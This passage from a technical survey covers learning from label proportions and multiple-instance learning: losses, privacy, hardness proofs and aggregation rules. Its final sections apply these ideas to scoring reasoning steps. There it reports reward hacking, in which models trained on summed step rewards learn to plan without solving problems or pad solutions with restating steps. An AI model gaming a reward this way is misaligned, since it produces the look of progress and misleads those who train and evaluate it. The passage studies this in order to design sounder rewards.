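However, the part of the loss that distinguishes instances is small. Suppose k = 100 and p = 0.3. A model that predicts 0.3 for everything has an instance loss of 0.21 and an expected bag-level loss of 0.0021. A better model with an instance loss of 0.17 reduces the bag-level loss only to 0.0017, while an error of 0.1 in the average prediction adds 0.0099. Multiplying the whole loss by 100 would not change this imbalance.

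Early in training, a model can therefore learn mostly to get the average right. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell animals from machines with bags of ten, using all the data for each update. With the bag-level loss, training made little progress for about 25 passes. Subtracting the mean-error term led to progress much sooner. The centred loss of Busa-Fekete and colleagues keeps a mean-error term but weights it correctly.

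The same calculation for the interpolating loss gives a prediction of p + (η(x) − p)/(1 + ρ(k − 1)), so a given ρ pulls predictions much closer to p in large bags than in small ones. With ρ = 0.1, the prediction for the instance with η = 0.9 is 0.62 in bags of ten and 0.36 in bags of 100.

If no model in the class equals η, the bag-level loss can select the wrong one. In an example from Li and colleagues, a third of instances are type A and positive, a third are type A and negative, and a third are type B and positive. The learner has to choose between a model that labels only type A positive, which is wrong on two thirds of instances, and one that labels only type B positive, which is wrong on one third. Only the type-A model gets the overall share of positives right. With bags of ten, its expected bag-level loss is 0.067, compared with 0.133 for the type-B model, so more data makes the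 learner more likely to choose the worse model. Li and colleagues think large neural networks mostly avoid this problem because they can come close to η.

### When shrinkage is worth accepting

The instance-level loss can still give better predictions when data are scarce. Javanmard and colleagues work out the trade-off for linear regression with random bags, normally distributed features and large samples. With 20 instances per feature and bags of ten, for example, the learner has two bag labels per feature. If the squares of the true coefficients sum to 1 and the noise in each label has variance σ², the bag-level loss is unbiased and has a squared error of σ² in the coefficients. The instance-level loss has a squared error of about 0.81 from shrinkage but only 0.005σ² from noise, so it does better when σ² is above 0.82.

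With 200 instances per feature, the instance-level loss gives a lower error only if the noise variance is above 15.5, because more data reduces the error from noise but not the error from shrinkage. In the paper's calculations, a value of ρ between 0 and 1 often gives a lower error than either 0 or 1.

They also trained a neural network to predict Boston house prices, with bags of 80 to 240 homes and 20 training runs for each ρ. The best ρ was 0 for bags of 80 and 1 for bags of 240, which fits the theory. But the data set has only 506 homes, so non-overlapping bags of 240 give at most two labels, and a model can learn little about single homes from those under any loss.

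### Bag size under differential privacy

Averaging labels partly hides individuals, but it does not by itself guarantee privacy. A method is ε-label differentially private if changing one person's label changes the probability of any output by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The usual approach is to add random noise in proportion to the largest effect one label can have. With yes-or-no labels, one person can change the mean of a bag of k labels by 1/k. For ε = 1, the noise needs a standard deviation of about 1.4 for a single label and 0.14 for the mean of ten.

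Larger bags need less privacy noise but leave fewer labels, and the loss determines which effect is stronger. Under the formulas of Javanmard and colleagues, with 20 instances per feature, moving from single labels to bags of five increases the error from privacy noise by 27% for the bag-level loss but divides it by 25 for the instance-level loss. Among bags of one to five, they found that single labels were best when ρ was small and bags of five were best when it was large. The best combination overall was the instance-level loss with bags of five.

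That result leaves out the bias from shrinkage. Their labels have no upper limit, so they cap each label at a level that rises slowly with the sample size, and the privacy noise rises with the cap. In the limit they analyse, this noise outweighs every other source of error.

The PriorBoost experiments of Javanmard and colleagues suggest that the bias matters in practice. With yes-or-no labels and privacy levels from ε = 0.01 to 100, larger bags gave worse predictions when they were formed at random, but better ones when the learner first sorted people by predicted label, so that members of a bag tended to have similar labels. With sorted bags of 64, the test loss at ε = 0.3 was already close to the loss without privacy noise.

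### Matching every proportion with the wrong labels

A flexible model can also minimise the bag-level loss without learning the correct instance labels. In a bag of ten with three positives, there are 120 ways to choose the three, and all of them match the proportion exactly. A network that can memorise its training data could pick a wrong set in every bag and still have a bag-level loss of zero, as could a network that predicts 0.3 for all ten instances. Both would do badly on new random bags, but the training loss doesn't show this.

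The instance-level loss does separate these two solutions. It is zero for the flat predictions and 0.21 for any choice of three definite positives, including the correct one. Minimising it therefore steers a flexible model away from memorising wrong labels, but towards making the same prediction for every instance.

Many recent methods, by contrast, keep the bag-level loss and add pseudo-labels, which are guesses at the hidden labels that the model then trains on as if they were real. An early version of this idea, in *∝SVM for learning with label proportions* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2013), searches for a classifier and instance labels together and penalizes labels that do not match the proportions.

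Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Label Proportions with Dual-proportion Constraints*, published a version for neural networks in March. For each bag of images, training works as follows:

1. The network predicts class probabilities for a lightly altered copy of each image, such as a flipped or cropped one.
2. The bag-level loss compares the average of these probabilities with the bag's proportions.
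3. An algorithm finds the most probable set of labels that matches the proportions exactly.
4. The network trains to predict these labels from heavily altered copies, skipping any label to which it gave a probability below 0.6.

For example, suppose two of four images are positive and the network predicts probabilities of 0.9, 0.65, 0.55 and 0.2 that each is positive. The images at 0.9 and 0.65 get positive labels, and the other two get negative ones. The network skips the label for the image at 0.55, because it gave "negative" a probability of only 0.45.

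The table shows accuracy on single test images. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and miniImageNet contains somewhat larger photographs in 100 classes. All the bags were random.

| Data set | Method | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 | k = 128 | Individual labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Proportion matching | 91.6% | 88.6% | 79.8% | 65.0% | 96.1% |
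| CIFAR-10 | Dual-proportion | 96.0% | 95.9% | 95.5% | 94.5% | 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | Proportion matching | 71.3% | 69.9% | 53.6% | 25.9% | 79.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Dual-proportion | 80.3% | 79.9% | 79.1% | 73.3% | 79.9% |
| miniImageNet | Proportion matching | 64.5% | 55.4% | 27.6% | 9.1% | 74.0% |
| miniImageNet | Dual-proportion | 66.9% | 59.5% | 38.6% | 19.0% | 74.0% |

Part of the fall in accuracy comes from having fewer labels, since CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images make 3,125 bags of 16 but only about 390 bags of 128. Some of the gain over proportion matching may also come from the heavily altered images, which the proportion-matching runs did not use. Ma and colleagues took the results for the other methods from an earlier paper.

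Pseudo-labels can also make results worse, because a network that trains on its own mistakes becomes more confident in them. One method in the same comparison combined proportion matching with pseudo-labels from SoftMatch, a technique designed for partly labelled data. Its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 80.1% with bags of 16 to 2.4% with bags of 32.

### Matching more than the average

Moment matching, which Ma and colleagues proposed in October 2026 in their paper on non-random bags, gets more information from each proportion. If three of the ten instances in a bag are positive, two drawn at random are both positive with probability (3 × 2)/(10 × 9), or about 0.067. The method compares this with the average product of the model's predictions over all pairs, and does the same for larger groups of instances. Predicting 0.3 for every instance gives 0.09, so it no longer fits perfectly.

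Once the average prediction is right, matching pairs amounts to setting a target for the variance of the predictions within the bag. On average, this target equals the variance of the true probabilities, whereas the instance-level loss pushes the variance of the predictions towards zero.

This can help when average totals do not determine the instance values, as when every bag is {A, B} and the averages give only a + b = 1. If the true probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 and the two labels are independent given the bag, both are positive 24% of the time, so ab = 0.24. Together, the two equations determine that the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, but not which type has the higher one.

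Ma and colleagues prove that adding larger groups never enlarges the set of best models if the true predictor is in the model class. They do not prove that the method converges to the true predictor.

In experiments on CIFAR-100, increasing the size of random bags from 16 to 128 images reduced accuracy from 71.1% to 17.7% for proportion matching and from 72.1% to 23.8% for moment matching. When bags of 128 were built from clusters of images instead, proportion matching reached 46.1% and moment matching 45.7%. At that size, how the images were grouped affected accuracy far more than which of the two methods was used.

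The gain was larger on images of 13 classes of blood cells, grouped mainly by patient. Macro-F1, a score that gives rare and common classes equal weight, was 29.1% for proportion matching and 69.8% for moment matching with groups of up to eight cells.

In these tests, EasyLLP reached 33.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 even with random bags of 16, compared with 93.5% for proportion matching. Its loss can become negative, and a flexible network can keep lowering it without learning the classes, so an unbiased loss is not enough to make training work. But Li and colleagues' loss, which subtracts the mean-error term, also reached 93.5% and had the highest accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random bags of 128.

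All these figures are the best test accuracies reached during training, so they are somewhat optimistic. The set-up also differs from the one used for the table, and the comparison did not include the dual-proportion method, so there is no direct evidence on which of the two newer methods is better.

### Choosing a loss for the task

The instance-level loss is enough for ranking instances if the bags are random and there is plenty of data, but it is risky when bags group related instances. In the earlier example, steps that cite a certain theorem are wrong 30% of the time, but half of the other steps in their solutions are wrong. Suppose another kind of step is wrong 90% of the time but appears in easy problems, where only a fifth of the other steps are wrong. If solutions have ten steps and the label is the share of wrong steps, the instance-level loss ranks the two kinds in the wrong order,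 with predictions of 0.48 for the theorem steps and 0.27 for the second kind.

The bag-level loss or an unbiased loss is the better choice when the probabilities must be calibrated. In tests by Applebaum and colleagues, the bag-level loss did best on small bags, though they chose each method's learning rate and stopping point by its test results. Hard pseudo-labels are a doubtful choice for calibration. If ten identical clicks each have a 0.3 chance of converting and the model predicts this, the dual-proportion method would label three positive and seven negative. It would then skip the positive labels as too uncertain and keep the negative ones, which have a probability of 0.7, and training on these would push the predictions below 0.3.

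The instance-level loss is the easiest to use when a system trains on a stream of single instances. Javanmard and colleagues point out that a separate system can form the bags and attach a label to each instance, so the learner doesn't need information about which instances belong together. The bag-level loss needs every member of a bag in the same training batch, which is hard to arrange for large bags. But for linear models, the bag-level loss needs only the average features of each bag, so the learner doesn't need access to any individual's details.

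Long episodes raise the same practical problem, because the bag-level loss requires a prediction for every step before each update. The instance-level loss amounts to spreading the return evenly over the steps. Randomized return decomposition falls between the two by estimating the total from a random sample of steps.

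## How hard the computation is

The data bounds in the earlier sections don't include the time a computer needs to find a model that makes the chosen loss small.

Suppose each click has 100 yes-or-no features, such as "on a phone", and converts exactly when it has at least one feature from an unknown list (an OR rule). There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible lists, and testing them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years. If every click is labeled, the learner can avoid this search by starting with all 100 features and crossing out every feature of each click that did not convert. The features that remain form a list that fits all the labels. But if the learner knows only that one click in each pair converted, it can't tell which click's features to cross out.

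Theorists call an algorithm efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check, including many puzzles and scheduling problems. An efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

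### Satisfied bags

In this literature, a model satisfies a bag if its predicted proportion of positives equals the observed one, and the learner tries to satisfy as many bags as possible. When each bag holds one instance, the share of bags satisfied is ordinary accuracy, and either "always positive" or "always negative" is right at least half the time. But if every bag contains one positive and one negative, neither model satisfies any bag, because they predict proportions of 1 and 0 and the observed proportion is 1/2. A random boundary may also satisfy almost none, because the two instances in a bag can be so similar that the boundary rarely passes between them.

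The measure is strict for large bags, since predicting 31 positives instead of 30 counts as a failure. On its own, it is also weak evidence of how well a classifier labels instances, as the earlier example of half-positive bags showed.

### Linear thresholds

When every instance is labeled, linear programming efficiently finds a linear threshold (the halfspace rule described earlier) that fits all the labels, if one exists. It also works when the members of each bag all have the same label, since the proportion then reveals every label, so the difficulty comes from bags that contain different labels.

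*Learnability of Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* (Saket, 2021) gives an algorithm for bags of at most two instances. Let g(x) be the weighted sum minus the cut-off, so that its sign gives the label. In a bag of two, the product of the two values of g is negative if the bag is mixed and positive if it is uniform. These conditions involve products of the unknown weights, which makes them hard to solve directly, so the algorithm solves a looser version called a semidefinite program. The solution maps each instance to a vector in a new space, where the two vectors from a mixed bag are more than 90° apart and those from a uniform bag are less than 90° apart.

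The algorithm then cuts this space with a random flat boundary through the origin, which corresponds to a linear threshold on the original features. The chance of separating two arrows is the angle between them divided by 180°, so on average the cut separates at least half the mixed bags and keeps at least half the uniform ones together. A uniform bag that stays together may still be on the wrong side, but choosing the better of the two ways to label the sides satisfies at least a quarter of the uniform bags on average.

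If 40% of the bags are uniform, linear programming satisfies those and possibly no others. The random cut satisfies half of the remaining bags and a quarter of the uniform ones, which is also 40% of the total. With any other mixture, one of the two methods does better, so running both and keeping the better result always satisfies at least 40% of the bags.

For bags of three, a proportion of 1/3 does not show which pairs have different labels. The next year, Saket's *Algorithms and Hardness for Learning Linear Thresholds from Label Proportions* gave a program that represents instances as arrows and places at least two arrows from every mixed bag (one containing both labels) 30° or more apart. A random cut therefore splits each mixed bag with probability at least 1/6. The split puts one instance on one side and two on the other, so labeling the sides at random gives the right number of positives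 half the time. Each mixed bag thus gets the right count with probability at least 1/12. For larger bags, the paper guarantees only that the model splits a share of the mixed bags of order 1/k, where k is the bag size, and the counts may still be wrong.

Much better guarantees are unlikely. Saket proved that, for any constant ε > 0, it is NP-hard to satisfy more than a 4/9 + ε fraction of the bags when k = 2, or more than 1/k + ε for general k. This holds even if some threshold satisfies every bag and the learner may combine any fixed number of thresholds.

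The factor 4/9 comes from bags on which a threshold that doesn't rely on any particular feature does no better than random labelling. If such a threshold labels each instance positive with probability a, it satisfies a mixed pair with probability 2a(1 − a) and an all-positive pair with probability a². When two thirds of the bags are mixed and the rest are all positive, the best choice is a = 2/3, which makes both probabilities 4/9.

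### ORs and parities

ORs are easier than thresholds to learn from individual labels, but harder to learn from pairs if the learner's answer must also be an OR. In *Hardness of Learning Boolean Functions from Label Proportions*, Guruswami and Saket (2024) prove that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can always find an OR that satisfies even 1% of the bags, or any other fixed fraction, even when each bag has at most two instances and some OR satisfies every bag. The same is true if the answer may be an AND of a fixed number of ORs.

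A linear threshold can represent any OR, so Saket's algorithm still satisfies at least 2/5 of these bags. The learner therefore does better by searching over linear thresholds than over ORs alone. Other wider classes can help less. For example, it is NP-hard to satisfy any fixed fraction greater than half of the bags if the learner must output a list of alternatives that each combine a fixed number of features, such as "on a phone and in the evening".

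The proof translates a puzzle called Label Cover into bags. The puzzle has points on the left and right, with links between them, and the solver chooses one option for each point. Each link has a table that matches every option on the right to one option on the left, and the solver satisfies the link by choosing a matching pair. It is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which some set of choices satisfies every link from hopeless ones in which no set satisfies more than a tiny fraction. The translation works as follows:

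1. Create a yes-or-no feature for each option of each right-hand point.
2. Pick a left-hand point and two random sets of its neighbours.
3. Divide the left-hand point's options at random into two groups.
4. Give the first instance the features for options of the first set of neighbours that match the first group. Give the second instance those of the second set that match the second group.
5. Label the bag as half positive.

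If the puzzle has a perfect solution, the OR that lists the chosen option of every right-hand point satisfies every bag. The neighbours' choices all match the same left-hand option, which is in exactly one of the two groups, so exactly one instance in each bag is positive.

In a hopeless puzzle, an OR might still satisfy many bags by listing just enough features to make one instance positive by luck. Guruswami and Saket prevent this by varying the number of neighbours over a huge range. In most bags, the sampled neighbours then have either many listed features or none, and if they have none, both instances are negative. If an OR satisfied a fixed fraction of the bags, the many listed features could be used to satisfy more links than is possible in a hopeless puzzle. An efficient learner could therefore distinguish the two kinds of puzzle.

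A parity labels an instance positive when it has an odd number of the features on a list. Parities are easy to learn from individual labels, because each label gives a linear equation in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. A bag with one positive and one negative instance also gives such an equation, so bags of two are easy too. For larger bags of size k, Guruswami and Saket show that it is NP-hard to find a parity that satisfies more than a fraction k/2ᵏ⁻¹ of the bags by any fixed margin. That fraction is about 0.31 for k = 5 and 0.02 for k = 10.

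Each hard bag contains one positive. A parity with a long list labels the instances in these bags almost at random, except that the number of positives is always odd or always even. If the number is odd, a bag of k instances has 2ᵏ⁻¹ equally likely labellings, and k of them have exactly one positive.

The table compares these limits with what efficient algorithms achieve on average over their random choices. In every row, some rule of the true type satisfies all the bags.

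| True rule | Model | Largest bag | Share an algorithm can satisfy | Share that is NP-hard to exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Threshold | 2 | 2/5 | 4/9 |
| Threshold | Threshold | 3 | 1/12 | 1/3 |
| OR | OR | 2 | No fixed share, unless P = NP | Any fixed share |
| OR | Threshold | 2 | 2/5 | 1/2 |
| Parity | Parity | 5 | 1/8 | 5/16 |
| Parity | Parity | 10 | 1/256 | 5/256 |

### Thresholds from Gaussian data

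NP-hardness means that no efficient algorithm works on every collection of bags, unless P = NP, but one may still work on ordinary data. Brahmbhatt and colleagues prove that thresholds are efficiently learnable when the instances come from a Gaussian distribution and are independent given their labels. Their guarantee covers errors on single instances, not just whether bags are satisfied.

Averaging the instances finds the boundary only in simple cases. The general method compares pairs drawn from a bag with and without putting the first instance back. If three of ten instances are positive, the two draws have different labels 42% of the time with replacement and 46.7% without. Pairs drawn without replacement are therefore slightly further apart on average, relative to the overall spread of the data, and the effect is strongest at right angles to the boundary. The learner estimates the spread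 for both kinds of pair and uses a standard matrix calculation to find the direction in which their ratio is largest. It then chooses the cut-off and, where the proportions allow it, the positive side, by checking which choice matches the label proportions of the most bags.

In bags of 100 with 30 positives, the two percentages are 42% and 42.4%. The smaller difference is harder to detect, which is one reason larger bags need more data here.

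### A single bag

*On the Complexity of Learning from Label Proportions*, by Fish and Reyzin (2020), studies a learner with one large bag, such as an opinion poll that reports only a candidate's total share. The learner must find a model in a given class that predicts the share of positives in the whole population. This would be trivial if any model were allowed, because the learner could choose one that predicts "positive" at random with the observed frequency.

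With the restriction, the task can be harder than learning from individual labels. For classes with a finite VC dimension, Fish and Reyzin show that an efficient method for matching proportions under every distribution would also give an efficient method for learning from individual labels. Suppose a learner has ten labelled instances, three of them positive. It gives each positive a weight of 10 and each negative a weight of 1, then uses the proportion method to find a model whose predicted positives weigh 30 in total. Only the correct labels give this total, because missing one positive would lose 10 and the seven negatives could add back at most 7.

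The reverse is false under standard assumptions about which problems are hard. For example, finding an OR that labels exactly 30 of 100 given clicks positive is a form of set-covering problem that is NP-hard in general. Fish and Reyzin expected more positive results for learners with several bags, but Saket later showed that learning from many small bags can be hard too.

They also give an efficient method for thresholds when the features are independent coin flips. It picks a random direction, sorts the instances along it and moves the cut-off until the right share is positive. This predicts the population's share well, but the direction is unrelated to the true rule, so the labels it gives single instances may be little better than guesses.

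### Yes-or-no bag labels

Even simple rules can be hard to learn from bag labels. Sabato and Tishby report a 1998 result by Auer, Long and Srinivasan about the rectangles used for drug molecules, which applies when the instances in a bag can depend on one another in any way. Being inside a rectangle is an AND over an instance's features, and the any-positive rule is an OR over instances, so bag labels can encode any OR of ANDs, a type of formula that is hard to learn. If an algorithm could always learn a rectangle in time polynomial in both the bag size and the number of features, every problem in NP would have an efficient randomised algorithm. When Sabato and Tishby wrote, it was still unknown whether efficient learning is possible if the answer need not be a rectangle.

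Sabato and Tishby's own algorithm shows what is sufficient for efficient learning. It uses an ordinary learner for single instances, which must tolerate one-sided errors: if some model in the class gets every negative example right, the learner has to do about as well as the best such model. For the any-positive rule and bags of ten, each round has four steps:

1. Give every instance the label of its bag.
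2. Weight instances from positive bags one tenth as much as those from negative bags, because up to nine of the ten positive labels may be wrong.
3. Run the single-instance learner and turn its model into a bag classifier with the any-positive rule.
4. Keep this classifier unless "always positive" does better.

A single classifier may be only slightly better than chance, so a technique called boosting trains a series of them, each with more weight on the bags that earlier ones got wrong, and combines them in a weighted vote. If some model in the class labels every bag correctly, the vote will be accurate on new bags, even if the instances are dependent.

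The theorem's algorithm is efficient only in a loose sense. With 10,000 training bags of ten instances each, it runs for about 106,000 rounds, and the number of bags it needs grows roughly with the square of the bag size instead of its logarithm. It outputs a vote among bag classifiers, not a single rule for instances. It doesn't contradict the hardness of rectangles, because it needs a learner that tolerates arbitrary one-sided errors, and nobody had found one for rectangles that is efficient when there are many features.

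Goel and Klivans point out that such learners are not known even for some simple classes, and their method does not need one. They assume that a bag's chance of a positive label is a known, smooth, increasing function of the average of its instance scores. Each score comes either from a sigmoid (a smoothed threshold) or from a halfspace with no instances close to its boundary. Once the features are suitably expanded, each score is approximately a weighted sum of them, so a bag's average score depends only on its average features. Each bag can then be treated as one ordinary training example, regardless of its size or how its instances depend on one another.

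The any-positive rule fits this scheme poorly. One positive in a group of ten gives an average of 0.1, so the function would have to rise from near 0 to near 1 as the average goes from 0 to 0.1. The data and computing time required grow as a power of this steepness.

### Neural networks and gradient descent

Engineers usually train a neural network on bag labels by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Saket notes that such methods have no useful worst-case guarantee, even when a linear threshold satisfies every bag. If P ≠ NP, no efficient training method can be guaranteed to beat the limits above for the types of model those limits cover.

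Large networks are mostly outside those types. Saket's result covers combinations of a fixed number of thresholds, whereas a network may have millions of units. If the bags don't overlap, a network that can memorise its data can satisfy them all, and the difficulty is finding labels that carry over to new data. The hard bags are also artificial, with instances arranged to encode a puzzle. On random bags of photographs in ten classes, the dual-proportion method described earlier did almost as well as training on individual labels.

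Goel and Klivans cite results that even very simple networks are also hard to learn from individual labels, without bags, in the worst case. The square loss of a single sigmoid unit, according to the results they cite, can have exponentially many bad local minima, where gradient descent may get stuck. Networks often train well despite this, so worst-case results don't reliably predict whether a particular run will succeed.

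The hardness results are a reason not to blame every failure on a shortage of data. If a network fits its training bags badly, the cause may be the search, noisy labels or a model that is too simple, and more bags of the same kind may not help. If it fits them well but scores single steps badly, the search worked, and the cause may be too little data or bags that don't determine the step values at all.

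## Which rule turns instance labels into a bag label

Step scores can also be inaccurate because the loss uses the wrong aggregation rule, and more data does not correct this. Suppose every solution has two steps, each step independently has a 50% chance of being wrong, and a solution fails if either step is wrong. An engineer trains a scorer with the bag-level square loss, counting a failure as 1, and so treats the verdict as the average of the two step labels. With unlimited data, the best scorer gives 0.25 to a right step and 1.25 to a wrong one, although the true labels are 0 and 1. Wrong steps score too high because a single wrong step has to bring the average close to 1. Right steps get a positive score because they often appear in failed solutions.

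Bag labels sometimes show that the rule is wrong. *A Review of Multi-Instance Learning Assumptions* (Foulds and Frank, 2010) gives the example of recognising photographs of beaches, where each photograph is a bag of regions. Beaches have both sand and water, whereas deserts have sand but no water and oceans have water but no sand. Under the any-positive rule, sand and water must both be negative, because sand appears in deserts and water appears in oceans. Beaches then contain nothing positive, so no set of instance labels fits all the photographs.

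If the data contain no photographs of oceans, however, the any-positive rule fits perfectly. The learner labels water positive and sand negative, and only a photograph of an ocean would show that this is wrong.

Accurate bag predictions are weak evidence that the assumed rule is correct. Foulds and Frank report that methods that don't follow the any-positive rule did very well on the musk data, the problem that inspired that rule. They also complain that researchers often don't state which rule they assume. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2008), in *Multi-Instance Multi-Label Learning*, say that it is generally difficult to know which assumption best fits a real task.

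### Rules that count instances

The table lists the main rules. In it, n is the number of positive instances in a bag, and n_c is the number that belong to concept c, such as "sand". Each instance i has either a score sᵢ between 0 and 1 or a list of numbers hᵢ that a neural network computes from the instance's description. The aᵢ are weights, and g is another network.

| Rule | Condition for a positive bag, or bag score | What the learner gets for one instance |
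|---|---|---|
| Any-positive | n ≥ 1 | A label |
| Presence | n_c ≥ 1 for every required concept | The concepts it belongs to |
| Threshold | n_c ≥ t_c for every required concept | The concepts it belongs to |
| Count | t_c ≤ n_c ≤ u_c for every required concept | The concepts it belongs to |
| Average | (s₁ + … + sₖ)/k | A score |
| Noisy-or | 1 − (1 − s₁) × … × (1 − sₖ) | A probability |
| p-norm | ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₖᵖ)/k)¹ᐟᵖ | A score |
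| Attention | g(a₁h₁ + … + aₖhₖ) | A weight |
| Additive | g(a₁h₁) + … + g(aₖhₖ) | A signed contribution |

*A Two-Level Learning Method for Generalized Multi-instance Problems* (Weidmann, Frank and Pfahringer, 2003) introduced the presence, threshold and count rules. Foulds and Frank explain them with keys. Under a presence rule, a door has several different locks, and a key chain is useful only if it has a key for each. Under a threshold rule, the door has three copies of one lock and each key works only once, so the chain needs three of that key. Under a count rule, a jailer also turns away anyone with too many keys of one kind. Each rule includes the previous one as a special case.

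Beach images follow a presence rule. Carbonneau and colleagues give traffic jams as an example where one positive instance is not enough, since a jam takes many cars. A grader who passes any solution with at most one mistake uses a count rule with an upper limit of one mistake.

When a bag's label depends on several concepts, a single instance is not positive or negative on its own. A region of sand helps make a photograph a beach scene only if another region shows water. The learner also may not recover the concepts. The algorithm of Weidmann and colleagues gives every instance the label of its bag and grows a decision tree that sorts the instances into groups. It then counts each bag's instances in each group and predicts the bag label from these counts. The groups can be useful for prediction even if none of them matches "sand" or "water".

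In principle, a good learner for the count rule can also handle problems that follow a narrower rule. But a broader rule allows more explanations of the same labels. For example, if the data contains only deserts and beaches, water must be the positive instance under the any-positive rule. Under the presence rule, a beach might require water alone or both water and sand, and the labels don't show which.

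### Rules that combine scores

*Logistic Regression and Boosting for Labeled Bags of Instances* (Xu and Frank, 2004) averages the instance predictions, assuming that all instances contribute equally and independently to the bag label. This might suit a film review whose overall verdict reflects the balance of its sentences. Averaging is a poor fit for the any-positive rule, because a single positive instance hardly raises the average of a large bag.

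Noisy-or gives the probability that at least one instance is positive, if the instance labels are independent given the descriptions. It overstates the chance of at least one error when errors share a cause, such as a misread question.

Sabato and Tishby analyse a family of rules that runs from the average to the maximum. The table shows their formula rescaled to scores between 0 and 1, where p is an exponent rather than the base rate. For one score of 1 and nine of 0, the bag score is 0.1 at p = 1, 0.32 at p = 2 and 0.79 at p = 10, and it approaches 1 as p grows. If no instance score changes by more than 0.05, the bag score can't change by more than 0.05 for any p. Their guarantees for bags rely on this property.

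All three rules give each instance a score directly.

### Weights and contributions

In *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018), the network learns how much each instance should count. The method has four steps:

1. A network turns each instance into a list of numbers, hᵢ.
2. A small second network gives each hᵢ a relevance score eᵢ.
3. The weight of an instance is exp(eᵢ) divided by the sum of these exponentials over the bag, so the weights add up to 1.
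4. A classifier predicts the bag label from the weighted average of the hᵢ.

Relevance scores of 2, 0, 0 and 0, for example, give weights of about 0.71, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10. Ilse and colleagues wanted to avoid the maximum because it can leave gradient descent with too little signal, and a fixed average because it cannot adapt to the data. They describe the weights as a proxy for instance scores and hope positive instances will get high weights.

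A weight is not a label, because the weights in every bag add up to 1. Ten equally relevant steps each get 0.1, whether all of them are right or all of them are wrong. Even if a bag of ten has no positives, some instance must get at least 0.1. An instance with a low weight can still matter, because a weight of 0.05 on a value of 100 adds more to the average than a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2. *Label-free Concept Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Histopathology* (2025) notes that low-weight patches of a tissue slide can still contribute substantially to a prediction. Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) say in *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification* that attention-based explanations don't faithfully capture how a model decides.

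Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022), in *Additive MIL*, point out that weights have no sign. Some healthy tissue looks like cancer, and a model may give it a high weight as evidence against cancer. On a map of the weights, this tissue looks the same as a tumour. If there are several possible diagnoses, the weights also don't show which one a patch supports.

To fix this, they apply the final network to each weighted patch separately and add the results, instead of averaging the patches first. A slide whose patches contribute 2.1, −0.8 and 0.3 has a total of 1.6, which corresponds to a probability of 0.83. These contributions account for the whole prediction, and each diagnosis has its own set.

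Making the model additive did not clearly reduce accuracy. For an attention model, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 83.0% on breast-cancer metastases, from 88.3% to 88.6% on types of lung cancer and from 87.8% to 91.5% on types of kidney cancer. The first gain is about seven of 129 test slides, and Javed and colleagues gave no error bars. The same change lowered the accuracy of a simpler model without attention on two of the three data sets.

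An instance's contribution shows how the model reached its prediction, so it can differ from the instance's label. A model that has learned to predict "spoon" by detecting forks will assign large positive contributions to forks. A patch's contribution can also change from slide to slide, because its weight depends on the other patches.

Adding contributions also limits what a model can represent. Suppose every photograph has two equally weighted regions, and a sand region contributes a and a water region b. A desert scores 2a, an ocean 2b and a beach a + b. The beach's score is always halfway between the other two, so it can't be higher than both. Javed and colleagues accept that their models are less flexible in principle, but found no practical case where this mattered.

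### Sum or minimum for reasoning steps

For reasoning steps, the main dispute is between the sum and the minimum. Because step scores usually give the probability that a step is right, rather than the probability that it is wrong, the any-positive rule for errors becomes a minimum over the scores, and noisy-or becomes a product.

Suppose nine of solution A's ten steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.2, while all ten steps of solution B score 0.8.

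| | Solution A | Solution B | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 8.75 | 8 | A |
| Mean | 0.875 | 0.8 | A |
| Minimum | 0.2 | 0.8 | B |
| Product | 0.126 | 0.107 | A, slightly |

If the scores are accurate probabilities and the steps are independent, the product is the chance that the whole solution is right. Solution A is then slightly better, despite its weak step. If B's scores all reflect the same doubt, its steps are either all right or all wrong, and B is right 80% of the time. A is right at most 20% of the time, however its errors are related. The minimum is the highest chance of success that the step scores allow, so choosing by the minimum amounts to assuming that errors occur together as much as possible.

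The rules also differ in how an extra step affects the score. If B gains a step that restates the question and scores 0.95, the sum rises from 8 to 8.95, the product falls to 0.102 and the minimum stays at 0.8. A model that maximises the sum can therefore raise its score by adding steps that only restate the question.

Jia and colleagues argue that sums and averages spread credit over all steps, regardless of which one caused the failure. They prefer the any-positive rule for errors, which they call the weakest-link principle. But a plain maximum over error scores failed in their preliminary experiments because the scorer quickly became an outcome reward model, with meaningful scores only for the final prefix. They therefore use the softmax-weighted average described earlier.

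### Replacing the sum in reinforcement learning

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) argue that summing step scores is the main reason models learn to exploit them during training. In standard reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. They replace this sum with the lowest of those rewards. Steps after the worst one get no credit or blame.

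Suppose a model writes two planning steps that the scorer likes, followed by two faulty calculations.

| Step | Reward | Credit with the sum | Credit with the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Planning | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.5 |
| 2. Planning | 0.8 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 3. Faulty calculation | −0.5 | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| 4. Faulty calculation | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0 |

If we ignore the baseline that training normally subtracts, the sum makes the first planning step more likely and the calculations less likely. Cheng and colleagues observed this pattern in a real training example and found that models learned to plan without solving the problem. The minimum makes the first three steps less likely.

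They approximate the minimum by multiplying each reward by a weight that is larger for lower rewards, so the rest of the training code can stay the same. At their setting, the worst step in the example keeps 88% of its reward and the other faulty step keeps 12%.

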